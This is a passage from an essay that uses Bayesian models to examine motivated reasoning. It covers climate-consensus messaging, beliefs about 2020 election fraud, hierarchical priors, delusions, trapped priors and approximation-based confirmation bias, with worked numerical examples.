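The clearest estimates of motivated reasoning range from almost nothing to about 10 percentage points. In Thaler's 2018 experiment, the odds participants gave to True News were about 1.6 times as high after an agreeable message as after a disagreeable one. If wishes affect trust equally in both directions, the motive factor is about 1.25 for welcome messages and 0.8 for unwelcome ones.

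A factor of 0.8 would have little effect on Ines's beliefs about her brakes. It would reduce the ratio she gives the mechanic's report from 8 to 6.4, so her credence that the pads are worn would rise from 0.30 to 0.73 instead of 0.77. To stay at 0.30, she would need a factor of one eighth. This comparison is rough, because a repair bill may be a stronger or weaker motive than party loyalty. But it suggests that when someone doesn't respond to strong evidence at all, a wish that affects only how they weigh that evidence is probably not the whole explanation.

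Small biases can compound, however. If Ines applied the same factor of 0.8 to ten separate reports, her odds that the brakes were faulty would be about a tenth of what the reports supported. By then her doubt would look like a strong prior, and an experimenter who controlled for prior beliefs would also remove most of the effect of her wishes.

Thaler found some evidence that this happens. How far participants favoured one party's messages accounted for 13% of the variation in their initial political beliefs, while age, gender, race, education, income, religion and home state together accounted for 7%. Past wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but so could party membership, which affects both what people want to hear and what they have already heard.

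## Surveys taken during real disputes

Researchers can also survey people involved in a real dispute and fit a Bayesian model to their answers, which means finding the probabilities that bring the model's output closest to those answers. Two studies have done this for beliefs that observers often attribute to motivated reasoning. One concerns doubt about human-caused climate change, and the other concerns the belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election.

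### A message about scientific agreement

For *Rational Irrationality* (2016), Cook and Lewandowsky surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online in early 2013. Some randomly chosen participants read a short text with a graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. All participants reported whether they accepted human-caused warming, how far they trusted climate scientists, and what percentage of those scientists they thought agreed. They also reported how strongly they supported unregulated free markets, which Cook and Lewandowsky used to measure political worldview.

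People who had seen the message put scientific agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who hadn't. The message had much less effect on what they believed about the climate, and this effect differed between the countries. In Australia, it raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong supporters of free markets. In the United States, it raised acceptance among most people, but among the strongest supporters of free markets it lowered both acceptance and trust in climate scientists.

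The evidence for this backfire effect is thin. Nobody answered the questions both before and after the message, so the study compares different people. The two countries differed in how worldview changed the message's effect, but that difference just missed statistical significance for acceptance of human-caused warming and just reached it for a related question about how much of recent climate change humans had caused. Cook and Lewandowsky also cite a 2015 American study by van der Linden and colleagues in which a shorter message about the consensus increased acceptance of climate change more among conservatives than among liberals.

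### What the fitted network assumes

Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a Bayesian network, extending the networks Jern and colleagues used for the death penalty. In the network, worldview affects both a person's belief in human-caused warming and their trust in climate scientists. The probability that the scientists will agree depends on both whether humans are causing warming and whether the scientists are trustworthy. The table shows the fitted probabilities of a scientific consensus.

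| If warming is... | and climate scientists are... | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-caused | trustworthy | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| human-caused | untrustworthy | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| not human-caused | trustworthy | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| not human-caused | untrustworthy | 0.84 | 0.48 |

We can calculate from these figures and the fitted priors how news of a consensus should change belief in human-caused warming. The worldview scale runs from 0 (no support for free markets) to 1 (complete support).

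| Support for free markets | US, before | US, after | Australia, before | Australia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In the American network, belief falls only when support for free markets is above about 0.7. The bottom row for Australia is an extrapolation, because few Australians in the sample supported free markets that strongly.

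Cook and Lewandowsky attribute the American backfire to the 0.84 figure. They take it to mean that Americans who reject human-caused warming and distrust climate scientists expect those scientists to announce a consensus anyway, perhaps because they collude or fall into groupthink. The Australian figure is only 0.48.

But expecting a fake consensus isn't enough to produce a backfire. Suppose untrustworthy scientists would announce a consensus with probability 0.84 whether or not humans were warming the climate. News of a consensus would then raise the strongest free-market supporter's belief in human-caused warming from 0.18 to 0.22, even though her trust in the scientists would fall from 0.28 to 0.06. Her belief falls to 0.08 only because of the 0.04 in the second row, which makes untrustworthy scientists about 20 times as likely to agree on human-caused warming if it isn't happening as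 if it is. Replacing the 0.04 with the Australian 0.94 removes the backfire, but replacing the 0.84 with the Australian 0.48 does not.

Cook and Lewandowsky had expected the second row to matter little, since few people accept human-caused warming and distrust the scientists who report it. The belief in that row is also strange, because a conspiracy to promote climate change would have no reason to stop promoting it if it were real. They didn't ask participants for any of these four probabilities, so the fit shows that a Bayesian with such beliefs would respond as the American conservatives appeared to, but not that the conservatives held them. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it could be rational to expect scientists to fake a consensus.

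### Sharing out the blame for a surprise

The election study uses a more general idea, which *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates with the planet Uranus. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. The prediction also depended on an *auxiliary hypothesis*, a further assumption that connects a theory to observations. Here the assumption was that no unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. The observations showed that the theory and the assumption couldn't both be true, but not which was false.

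Bayes' rule divides the blame between them. Let *h* be the credence in the central theory and *a* the credence in the auxiliary hypothesis if the theory is true. If the surprise rules out only the combination of the two, and every other combination predicts it with certainty, then:

new credence in the theory = h × (1 − a) / (1 − h × a)

Suppose an astronomer had credence 0.95 in Newton's theory and, independently, 0.50 that there was no further planet. After seeing the orbit, her credence in the theory should fall only to 0.90, while her credence that there is no further planet, which was less secure, should fall to 0.05. If she had been 0.99 sure that there was no further planet, her credence in Newton's theory would have dropped to 0.16.

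In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams worked out that a hidden planet could explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and a year later astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He died believing in it, but this time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit without another planet. Someone can therefore divide the blame correctly between a theory and the assumptions used with it and still reach the wrong answer, and it took a separate observation to confirm that Neptune existed.

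Gershman stresses that a theory can survive contrary evidence in this way without anyone wanting it to be true. The formula requires an alternative explanation that makes the surprising observation nearly certain, and he cites evidence that people prefer such explanations. He doesn't deny that motivated reasoning occurs, and he considers it an open question whether people are rational in the way he describes.

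### Hypothetical winners during the 2020 count

A voter whose candidate loses unexpectedly may hold the central belief that most voters preferred him and the auxiliary hypothesis that the count was honest. *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager, 2023) tested this account on 1,642 Americans. Dartmouth's report on the study, *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems*, describes the method. On 4 November 2020, while six key states were still counting, participants said which candidate they wanted to win and how strongly. They also estimated how likely he was to win without fraud, and how likely it was that fraud would affect the outcome. The researchers then showed each participant, at random, a map on which either Joe Biden or Donald Trump had won, and asked about fraud again.

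Supporters of both candidates believed more strongly in fraud if the map showed their candidate losing, and less strongly if it showed him winning. The shifts were larger among people with stronger preferences. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so could Bayesian updating by people whose wishes had no effect on their beliefs.

Take a voter called Nora. Before the result, she has credence 0.80 that her candidate would win an honest count and, independently, 0.20 that there will be enough fraud to decide the election. If there is, she has credence 0.90 that it will favour his opponent. Her candidate can lose in two ways:

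- He loses an honest count, with probability 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.
- Fraud hands the election to his opponent, with probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18.

If he loses, her credence in decisive fraud should therefore rise to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53. If he wins, it should fall to 0.03. The table compares her with three voters who each differ from her in one prior.

| Voter | Credence in fraud after a loss | Credence in fraud after a win | Credence after a loss that her candidate was the real winner |
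|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Thinks an honest count could go either way (0.50) | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Thinks fraud could favour either side (0.50) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Thinks decisive fraud very unlikely (0.02) | 0.08 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |

Nora's beliefs satisfy the martingale property because 0.53 and 0.03, weighted by the probabilities of a loss and a win, average to 0.20. If stronger supporters are also more confident that their candidate is ahead and that only the other side would cheat, their beliefs will shift more, as they did in the survey.

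The model that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues fitted uses the same three beliefs, about the true winner, the amount of fraud and who would benefit from it. It has no information about whom a participant wanted to win, yet it predicted the partisan differences accurately. It did better than models in which people update towards what they want, and better than simpler Bayesian models that left out part of the system of beliefs. About a third of the participants attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud. Nora's priors wouldn't take her that far, but someone with credence 0.98 in an honest win, 0.30 in decisive fraud and 0.95 that it would favour the opponent should end up with credence 0.95 that fraud decided the loss.

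Other evidence from the same election suggests that surprise at a result can reduce trust in the count, even when the result is welcome. *Suspicious Minds* used a national survey in which people rated how accurately officials would count the ballots and, after the vote, how accurately they had. Losing voters who hadn't expected to lose lowered their ratings about half a point more than those who had. Ratings also fell, but by less, among independents and Biden voters who hadn't predicted his victory. Disappointment can't explain the drop among the Biden voters, who got the result they wanted.

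### Whether wishes shaped the priors

The model explains how someone like Nora responds to a loss, but not why she was so sure of her candidate or so suspicious of his opponents. If she held those beliefs because she liked them, her preferences had already biased her beliefs before the survey began. Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2022) hint at this in a conference abstract on the same data, which attributes the results to "rational inference from biased prior beliefs".

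A modest bias in each prior would be enough to produce a large error in the conclusion. If the evidence available to Nora supported credences of 0.60 that her candidate was ahead, 0.10 that there would be decisive fraud, and 0.60 that such fraud would favour his opponent, then after a loss her credence in fraud should be 0.14, not 0.53. Her actual priors halve the probability that he loses an honest vote, multiply the odds of decisive fraud by 2.25, and make it 1.5 times as probable that such fraud favours the opponent. Together, these make the odds that fraud explains the loss 6.75 times as high as they should be. In Thaler's experiment, people's politics changed the odds they gave a source by a factor of only about 1.6, but three distortions of that size would multiply to about 4.

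The model comparison can't show whether wishes had already affected the three priors, because the Bayesian model would fit equally well either way. It does provide evidence against wishes distorting how people responded to the map, since the rival models that allow for this fit worse. The researchers measured the priors the day after the election, following months of false claims about postal voting.

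Some people evidently distrusted elections long before they had any wish about the 2020 election. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* (2021) uses national surveys from 2012, 2016, 2018 and 2020, and finds that beliefs in election fraud were common and stable, and only occasionally related to party. But in August 2020, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues asked about six kinds of fraud for *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*. For five of them, people who had voted for Trump in 2016 were already more likely than Hillary Clinton's voters to think there were thousands of cases or more. That gap could come from wishes or from hearing Trump's claims about fraud, which he had made since 2016.

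To separate priors from wishes, a researcher would have to assign the priors. Gershman describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2018, in which players chose between two mines in search of gold. Some players were told that a tycoon sometimes secretly filled the chosen mine with gold, and others that a bandit sometimes filled it with rocks. All the players wanted gold, but those told about the bandit had more reason to dismiss rocks as sabotage, and they learned less from bad results than those told about the tycoon. Across both conditions, players still favoured good news. An auxiliary belief can therefore change how people treat unwelcome evidence while their wishes stay the same, but in this experiment it didn't account for all of the bias. Surveys of voters can't make this comparison because researchers can't randomly assign people a long-held distrust of vote counters.

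### Lost court cases

Trump's campaign challenged the results in court, and by mid-December 2020 it had lost at least 60 cases, according to a news article that Lavigne and colleagues quote. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* argues that people who kept believing in fraud were rational, given strongly skewed priors. But a skewed prior about fraud isn't enough to explain why they stayed convinced. Suppose each loss was 1.25 times as probable in an honest election as in a rigged one, and each was independent evidence. Sixty losses would divide the odds of fraud by about 650,000, lowering even a credence of 0.999 to below 0.002. To stay convinced, a Bayesian would also have to think the rulings were almost no evidence either way, perhaps because judges would reject such cases whatever the facts.

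Some Trump voters said in advance that court rulings would affect whether they accepted the 2020 election result. *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud* (Pennycook and Rand, 2021) surveyed 617 Trump voters on 10 November 2020, three days after news organizations declared Biden the winner. About 65% thought Trump had probably won, and only 22% accepted Biden's victory as legitimate. But 46% said they would accept it if Trump lost his legal challenges without conceding, while 40% said that neither defeat in court nor a concession would convince them.

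Trump did lose in court, and he didn't concede. Yet in spring 2021 only about a quarter of Republican voters said Biden had won legitimately, and PolitiFact reported that the share was about the same more than a year later. Trump voters and Republican voters aren't quite the same group, but if these were the same people, many would seem to have abandoned the conditional credences they had stated in November, as Ines did when she saw the repair bill. They may also have predicted their own reactions badly, as people often do.

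Besides the verdicts, Trump's supporters had also heard him keep saying that he had won. Nussbaum (2026) argues in *Why do So Many People Believe* that this counted as evidence for supporters who considered him competent and thought he understood their struggles. A supporter could therefore have meant what she said in November and still not have been persuaded. To tell whether she had violated conditionalization, researchers would need to know how honest she thought Trump and the courts were.

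Pennycook and Rand also found that Trump voters who knew more about politics were more likely to believe he had won, while those who did better on a test of analytic thinking were less likely to. Arguments about whether clever people are more biased often treat political knowledge and careful reasoning as one thing, but here they were related to the false belief in opposite ways.

### Corrections that believers seldom saw

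People can also keep a false belief because little evidence against it reaches them. In January 2021, Lavigne and colleagues randomly assigned some of 3,847 Americans to read a shortened Associated Press fact-check of Trump's claims. Reading it lowered belief in false statements about fraud by 0.20 points on a four-point scale. They found no sign that the effect was weaker among people who approved of Trump. Readers didn't simply reject the correction, though their beliefs may have changed less than the evidence justified.

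Outside the experiment, most Trump supporters saw no such material. Lavigne and colleagues recorded the web browsing of 1,596 people from September 2020 to January 2021, and used a language model to identify articles that challenged claims of fraud with facts and evidence. Biden supporters viewed 14.3 of these articles on average, and Trump supporters 3.5. A few heavy readers inflated both averages. At least one article was seen by 45% of Biden supporters and 36% of Trump supporters.

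Trump supporters didn't read less news overall. They read fewer articles about fraud, 18 on average against 33 for Biden supporters, and they used different outlets. But they viewed more articles that didn't question the fraud claims at all, 8.9 on average against 5.5. For the articles that challenged the claims, Lavigne and colleagues estimated how much of the gap of 10.8 would disappear if they reshuffled one kind of choice at a time:

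| Choice reshuffled | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Which outlets people used for news about fraud | 45% |
| Whether people read about fraud or another topic | 33% |
| Which articles about fraud people read within an outlet | 3% |

So Trump supporters who missed corrections had seldom picked agreeable articles over them at an outlet that offered both. Some may have avoided the subject because it was unpleasant, and others may just have kept to their usual websites. The browsing data can't distinguish these explanations and leave out television, social media and mobile apps.

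Avoiding corrections complicates the Bayesian defence of these voters. Someone who never sees a correction doesn't break Bayes' rule by not responding to it. But if she knows that her usual sources would seldom report evidence against fraud, the lack of such reports should barely increase her confidence that no such evidence exists.

### The belief in 2026

More than five years after the election, many Republicans still believe it was stolen from Trump. In April 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,557 adults found that 63% of Republicans said so (The Star, *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, 2026). ThePrint's version of the story adds that this share has changed little in recent years. In June, YouGov (2026) found that 50% of Republicans and 28% of all Americans thought the election was "rigged". Among Republicans, the figure was 66% for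 those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement and 32% for the rest. The two polls used different wording, so the lower figure in June doesn't show that the belief was fading.

Confidence in newer elections has changed much more. According to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026), 22% of Republicans trusted the national vote count after Trump's defeat in 2020, but more than 80% did after his victory in 2024. After the party's losses in the November 2026 midterms, the figure was 52%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Democrats who expected the coming election to be fair and accurate fell from 77% in summer 2024 to 58% in summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 47% to 55%.

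Republicans' confidence hardly changed between that July, when 55% expected a fair election, and after the defeat, when it stood at 52%. The pollsters asked different questions, so this comparison is rough. The fall from over 80% to 52% looks like a large reaction to losing because it compares confidence after two different elections. If confidence did hold steady from July, one possible reason is that many Republicans expected to lose and so had little need to explain the defeat by fraud.

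## Hierarchical and hyperprior models of bias

Voters who expected fraud in 2020 already had opinions about elections in general, and those opinions affected how they interpreted one particular count. A *hierarchical model* represents this dependence with beliefs at several levels, where the higher levels set the expectations used at the lower ones. Ruth's opinion of one garage, for example, depends on what she thinks garages are like. If her general opinion is wrong, she may misread evidence about every garage she visits, even if she follows Bayes' rule each time.

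### Learning what a kind of source is like

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how people could learn such general opinions. They start with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the whole bag is black. She could normally infer very little from a single marble, but she has learned that each bag is uniform in colour. Kemp and colleagues call this knowledge an *overhypothesis*, meaning abstract knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses a learner considers.

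Their model has three levels. The lowest is the mix of colours in each bag. Above it are two numbers that describe the whole stack: β is the average share of black marbles, and α measures how far each bag resembles that average. When α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour. The top level is a vague expectation about α and β, which the researchers fix in advance. The model learns the other two levels together by Bayes' rule. For given values of α and β:

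chance that the next marble is black = (α × β + black marbles drawn from this bag) / (α + all marbles drawn from this bag)

The same formula applies to garages. Suppose Ruth thinks a quarter of all fault reports are invented, and she visits a garage she knows nothing about.

| Ruth's general view of garages | Chance the first report is invented | Chance the next is, after one invented report | Chance the next is, after one honest report |
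|---|---|---|---|
| Each is almost entirely honest or dishonest (α = 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| All are a similar mixture (α = 20) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Two drivers can therefore agree about how common dishonesty is and react very differently to catching a mechanic in one lie.

People seem to use overhypotheses. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues in 1983, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that tribes are uniform in skin colour but not in weight. The model of Kemp and colleagues makes similar judgments after it is given data on 20 tribes with these patterns. A model that learns about each tribe separately can't do this, because nothing it learns about the first 20 affects its predictions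 about the next.

Kemp and colleagues also found that their model sometimes learns the general pattern faster than the specific facts. Ruth could become confident that garages are either honest or crooked before she knows much about any one garage.

### How precision sets the weight of evidence

In Gerber and Green's model, estimates and observations count in proportion to their precision, or inverse variance. If the prior and the error in the observation both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives this weighted average:

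new estimate = (prior precision × prior estimate + data precision × observation) / (prior precision + data precision)

new precision = prior precision + data precision

Suppose Ruth thinks her brake pads are 6 mm thick, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so her prior precision is 1/4. The mechanic's gauge reads 2 mm. If she thinks its errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the reading has a precision of 1 and her new estimate is 2.8 mm. If she thinks their standard deviation is 4 mm, the reading has a precision of 1/16 and her estimate falls only to 5.2 mm.

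If she does not know how good the gauge is, she needs a hyperprior over its precision, and each reading changes her opinion of both the gauge and the pads.

| Ruth's view of the gauge | Estimate after a reading of 2 mm | Estimate after a reading of 0 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (standard deviation 1 mm) | 2.8 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Poor (standard deviation 4 mm) | 5.2 mm | 4.8 mm |
| Equally likely to be either | 4.3 mm | 4.4 mm |

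In the last row, the more alarming reading changes her estimate slightly less. A reading of 2 mm lowers her credence that the gauge is accurate from 0.50 to 0.38, while a reading of 0 mm lowers it to 0.12. If she were sure of the gauge's precision, a more extreme reading would always change her estimate more.

Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, tested whether people have expectations of this kind about their own senses. In their first experiment, 34 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The colour of the dots usually indicated whether the motion would be clear or faint, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. On the trials used to test the effect of colour, the motion was always of medium strength. Participants said they were confident 71% of the time when the colour suggested clear motion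 and 64% of the time when it suggested faint motion, but they were no more accurate when it suggested clear motion. People can therefore feel surer of what they have seen just because they expected to see it well.

### Distrust that evidence can and can't overcome

A hyperprior about a class of sources can also determine whether any number of reports will persuade someone. Suppose a reader has credence 0.1 in a claim, H, and credence 0.01 that a class of sources is accurate, meaning that each source independently reports the truth about H 90% of the time. Otherwise she thinks the whole class is worthless, which could mean that the sources toss coins or that they assert H whatever the facts.

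| Sources that have asserted H, with none denying it | Credence in H if worthless sources toss coins | Credence in H if worthless sources always assert H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Twenty sources who were tossing coins would all assert H less than once in a million times. Twenty accurate sources would all assert it about 12% of the time if H were true. So if a reader suspects coin-tossing, twenty reports of H raise her credence that the sources are accurate from 0.01 to 0.99. If she instead suspects that the sources always assert H, the same reports lower that credence to about 1 in 8,000, because such sources would agree every time.

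Both readers start with the same low trust in the sources, and both follow Bayes' rule. The second would change her mind given the right evidence, though she is easy to mistake for a dogmatist. If a twenty-first source denied H, her credence in H would jump to almost 1, because the denial would prove that the sources don't always assert H, and she would then have to count the other twenty reports as evidence.

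Even a small suspicion of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose a third reader gives credence 0.98 to coin-tossing, 0.01 to accuracy and 0.01 to sources who always assert H. Her credence in H peaks at 0.13 after nine matching reports and falls back to 0.11 after twenty. If eighteen sources asserted H and two denied it, her credence would be 0.65, so someone trying to persuade her would do better to show her the two denials than to hide them.

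### Delusions as misplaced precision

Some psychiatrists think mistakes about precision help to explain delusions, which are beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. In 2009 Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith proposed that delusions could be reasonable attempts to explain faulty signals of surprise. Adams, Stephan and colleagues developed a similar theory in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (2013), in which the brain predicts what it will sense and adjusts its beliefs when the prediction is wrong. It gives more weight to errors it expects to be precise. They argue that in psychosis the brain gives too much precision to the senses compared with its higher-level beliefs.

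They illustrate this with a car whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. The driver takes the car to a garage, which finds no fault, but the light keeps flashing. She begins to suspect the garage, and then the guide that recommended it. She sounds slightly paranoid to anyone who hasn't seen the warning light flashing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that her prior credence in a fault is 0.10, the light flashes six times, and the garage's verdict is 20 times as probable if the car is sound as it is if the car has a fault. If each flash is only 1.1 times as probable with a fault as without one, her credence should end up at 0.01. If she thinks each flash is 5 times as probable with a fault, it will end up at 0.99. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the second she uses the wrong figure for the light. In this theory, the brain combines evidence with beliefs correctly but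 assigns the wrong precision to the evidence.

Adams and colleagues tested the idea mainly with simulations. They lowered the precision of high-level beliefs relative to the senses in a single model of the brain, and used the model to simulate abnormal responses to unexpected events, abnormal eye movements in tracking a moving object, and mistakes about who caused an action. They also cite evidence that some patients perceive certain things more accurately than other people do. Most people see a hollow mask as a protruding face because they expect faces to protrude, but people with acute psychosis are less susceptible to this illusion.

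The beads task provides further evidence. Participants see beads drawn from an urn in which 85% are one colour and 15% another, and decide which colour is more common. People with delusions tend to decide sooner and, when they can keep revising their answer, are more willing to change it after seeing contrary beads. This fits the idea that they give new evidence too much weight. But deciding early isn't always a mistake, because two beads of the same colour already justify a credence of 0.97 that this colour is more common.

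The willingness to revise is hard to reconcile with how fixed delusions are. Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Everything is connected* that people hold delusions with certainty, even though schizophrenia is thought to involve less certainty in the brain's model of the world. One proposal is that the brain compensates for weak expectations at low levels of this model with very strong beliefs at high levels. Another is that delusions begin during a period of uncertainty and harden later.

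Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, examined 74 models that include an explanation of why delusions persist, 18 of them Bayesian. They found some support for the idea that strong high-level beliefs affect how people with psychosis perceive things and use evidence, but no model whose causal claims had full empirical support. They also ask why the fault in precision should affect some levels and not others, and why it doesn't distort many more of a person's beliefs. Some people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, briefly realize that this is false. If high-level beliefs control perception, that insight ought to change how the supposed impostor looks to them, but the delusion returns.

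Lincoln and colleagues propose a demanding test for theories that explain delusions by a lasting deficit. The deficit should predict delusions over time, and reducing it should make them much easier to give up. If a treatment corrected how patients weighed sensory evidence but did not weaken their delusions, that would count against misplaced precision as the reason delusions persist.

### Trapped priors

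A *trapped prior* is a belief so strong that it determines how a person experiences the evidence, so that even contrary evidence reinforces it. In the standard example, someone with a phobia of dogs spends an hour with a calm, friendly dog, but she sees its playful jump as an attack and leaves more frightened than before. Some writers think political beliefs can become trapped in the same way.

A strong prior isn't enough to produce this. Suppose her credence that dogs are dangerous is 0.90, and friendly behaviour from a dog is three times as probable if dogs are safe as if they are dangerous. Bayes' rule lowers her credence to 0.75 after one friendly meeting and below 0.001 after ten.

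She may be using her prior twice. After seeing the friendly behaviour, she still thinks the dog is probably dangerous, so she experiences the meeting as a narrow escape. If she then remembers it as a new encounter with a dangerous dog, and gives that memory a likelihood ratio of 3, her credence rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and each further meeting raises it again.

On these figures the tipping point is a credence of 0.75. Someone who starts below it experiences the dog as friendly and becomes less afraid. Stronger evidence can also free someone who starts above it. The woman who started at 0.90 will experience a caged puppy as harmless when its behaviour is 20 times as probable if dogs are safe as if they are dangerous. This could explain why therapists often begin with pictures and puppies. Fear might also trap more people by reducing how much they notice. If it lowered the likelihood ratio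 of the dog's friendly behaviour from 3 to 1.25, anyone with a credence above 0.56 would be trapped.

People with trapped priors violate Bayes' rule by treating an experience that the prior has already shaped as independent evidence. They can do this without wanting the belief to be true, so trapped priors don't explain why people tend to believe what benefits them.

The evidence for trapped political beliefs is weak. Supporters of the idea cite the 1979 death-penalty experiment, but later researchers seldom found the same polarization when they measured beliefs directly. The chatbot conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories, although a defender could reply that specific, well-chosen evidence should free a trapped prior. A fair test would show the same clear evidence to people with different levels of confidence. If the most confident people changed their odds by the same factor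 as everyone else, their priors would not be trapped.

### Expectations that count twice

Researchers have found better evidence for double counting in visual perception. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, studied decisions that require combining several brief images. In their model, the brain uses its current guess to interpret each new image, then uses that interpretation to update the guess. To update correctly, it has to subtract the guess's influence on the interpretation. If it subtracts too little, it counts early evidence more than once.

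Suppose an observer sees two blurry images whose evidence should cancel out. The first is twice as probable if the answer is "left" as if it is "right", and the second is the reverse. After the first image, her odds are 2 to 1 for "left". If she fully expects the second image to agree with her guess, that expectation exactly offsets what she sees, and the image looks neutral. If she then treats it as neutral evidence, her odds stay at 2 to 1, though they should have returned to even. If the images had come in the opposite order, she would have favoured "right".

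This effect should be strongest when each image is unclear but almost certain to match the right answer, because the observer's guess then gives her a strong expectation about the next image. If the images are clear but often match the wrong answer, her guess does little to help her predict the next one, so she has little to double count.

Lange and colleagues tested this prediction on 12 people, who watched ten images in under a second and decided whether they mostly tilted left or right. The images were noisy but mostly tilted the same way in one condition, and clear but mixed in the other. Observers tended to give early images more weight, or all images equal weight, in the noisy condition, and to weight all images equally or give later ones more in the mixed condition. As predicted, all 12 gave later images relatively more weight in the mixed condition than in the noisy one, and the shift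 was clear for 9 of them.

Lange and colleagues fitted a model in which early images could get more weight on average for two reasons. A self-reinforcing process could favor them, or a stopping rule could make people ignore later images once they have made up their minds. Removing the self-reinforcing process eliminated almost all of the preference for early images, while removing the stopping rule eliminated only about 18% of it. It would have counted against the theory if the stopping rule had accounted for the effect, or if the same observers had weighted the images in the same way in both conditions.

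The departure from Bayes' rule here comes from approximation. In one version of the model, the brain estimates probabilities from a small number of random samples, and the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. The observers had no stake in which way the images tilted, so a confirmation bias can arise without any wish for a particular answer. But a process that takes less than a second in vision may not work the same way when someone thinks about politics for years.

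### Forgetting why one trusts a source

Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, apply a similar idea to beliefs about sources. In their example, Alice has no opinion about vaccines until her neighbour Bob tells her they are dangerous, which makes her slightly suspicious of them. When he repeats the claim, it fits what she now thinks, so she trusts him more and finds his next warning more persuasive. Eventually she is convinced that vaccines are dangerous and that Bob is an expert. She has forgotten that each belief rests on the other and that both could be wrong.

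A perfect Bayesian would remember how her belief is connected to her trust in its source by keeping a separate probability for each combination, such as "vaccines are safe and Bob is unreliable". Someone with 300 yes-or-no beliefs would need about 10⁹⁰ probabilities to keep track of every connection, but only 600 if she treated the beliefs as independent. In their BIASR model, Pilgrim and colleagues propose that people correctly update belief and trust together, then save memory by forgetting how the two are related. The same shortcut made a second report backfire in Olsson and Angere's model of a witness.

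The shortcut can make people polarize even if they start with the same opinion of every source. Suppose a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. A believer and a doubter of a claim both give each source an even chance of being reliable. One source denies the claim five times, and then another asserts it five times.

| | Believer, exact Bayes | Believer, BIASR | Doubter, exact Bayes | Doubter, BIASR |
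|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After five denials from the first source | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After five assertions from the second source | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The two sets of reports should cancel out, but under BIASR both people end up more extreme. The doubter's view shifts more because the source that agreed with her spoke first. By the time the second source speaks, she is so sure of her view that she quickly dismisses that source as unreliable. If the sources had spoken in the opposite order, the believer's view would have shifted more.

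Pilgrim and colleagues simulated the results of two earlier experiments rather than collecting new data. In one, by Carlson, Meloy and Russo, people chose between two restaurants that were equally good overall. Participants preferred the restaurant whose best feature came first when they learned about the restaurants one feature at a time, but not when they saw each restaurant's features together on one page. BIASR predicts this because someone who considers all the evidence at once has no chance to forget the connections between steps.

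In the other experiment, by David Redlawsk, people followed a mock election campaign. Those who judged the candidates as they went along liked their favourite more after reading something negative about him, while those who expected a memory test liked him less. Pilgrim and colleagues had to assume that participants considered unreliable sources anti-reliable to reproduce the increase in liking. Redlawsk had also told the second group that its members would have to justify their choice, so they may just have tried harder to be accurate.

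Researchers could test this directly by persuading people of a claim through one source, then proving the claim false and asking how much they still trust the source. If people remember why they trusted it, their trust should fall sharply, whereas under BIASR it should persist. The experiment by Hey and colleagues hints at a similar failure in the other direction, since readers who learned about a source's credibility only after reading its message didn't use that information. But if people were just as biased when they considered all the evidence together, forgetting the connections couldn't be the main cause of the bias.

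### Choosing a belief for its value

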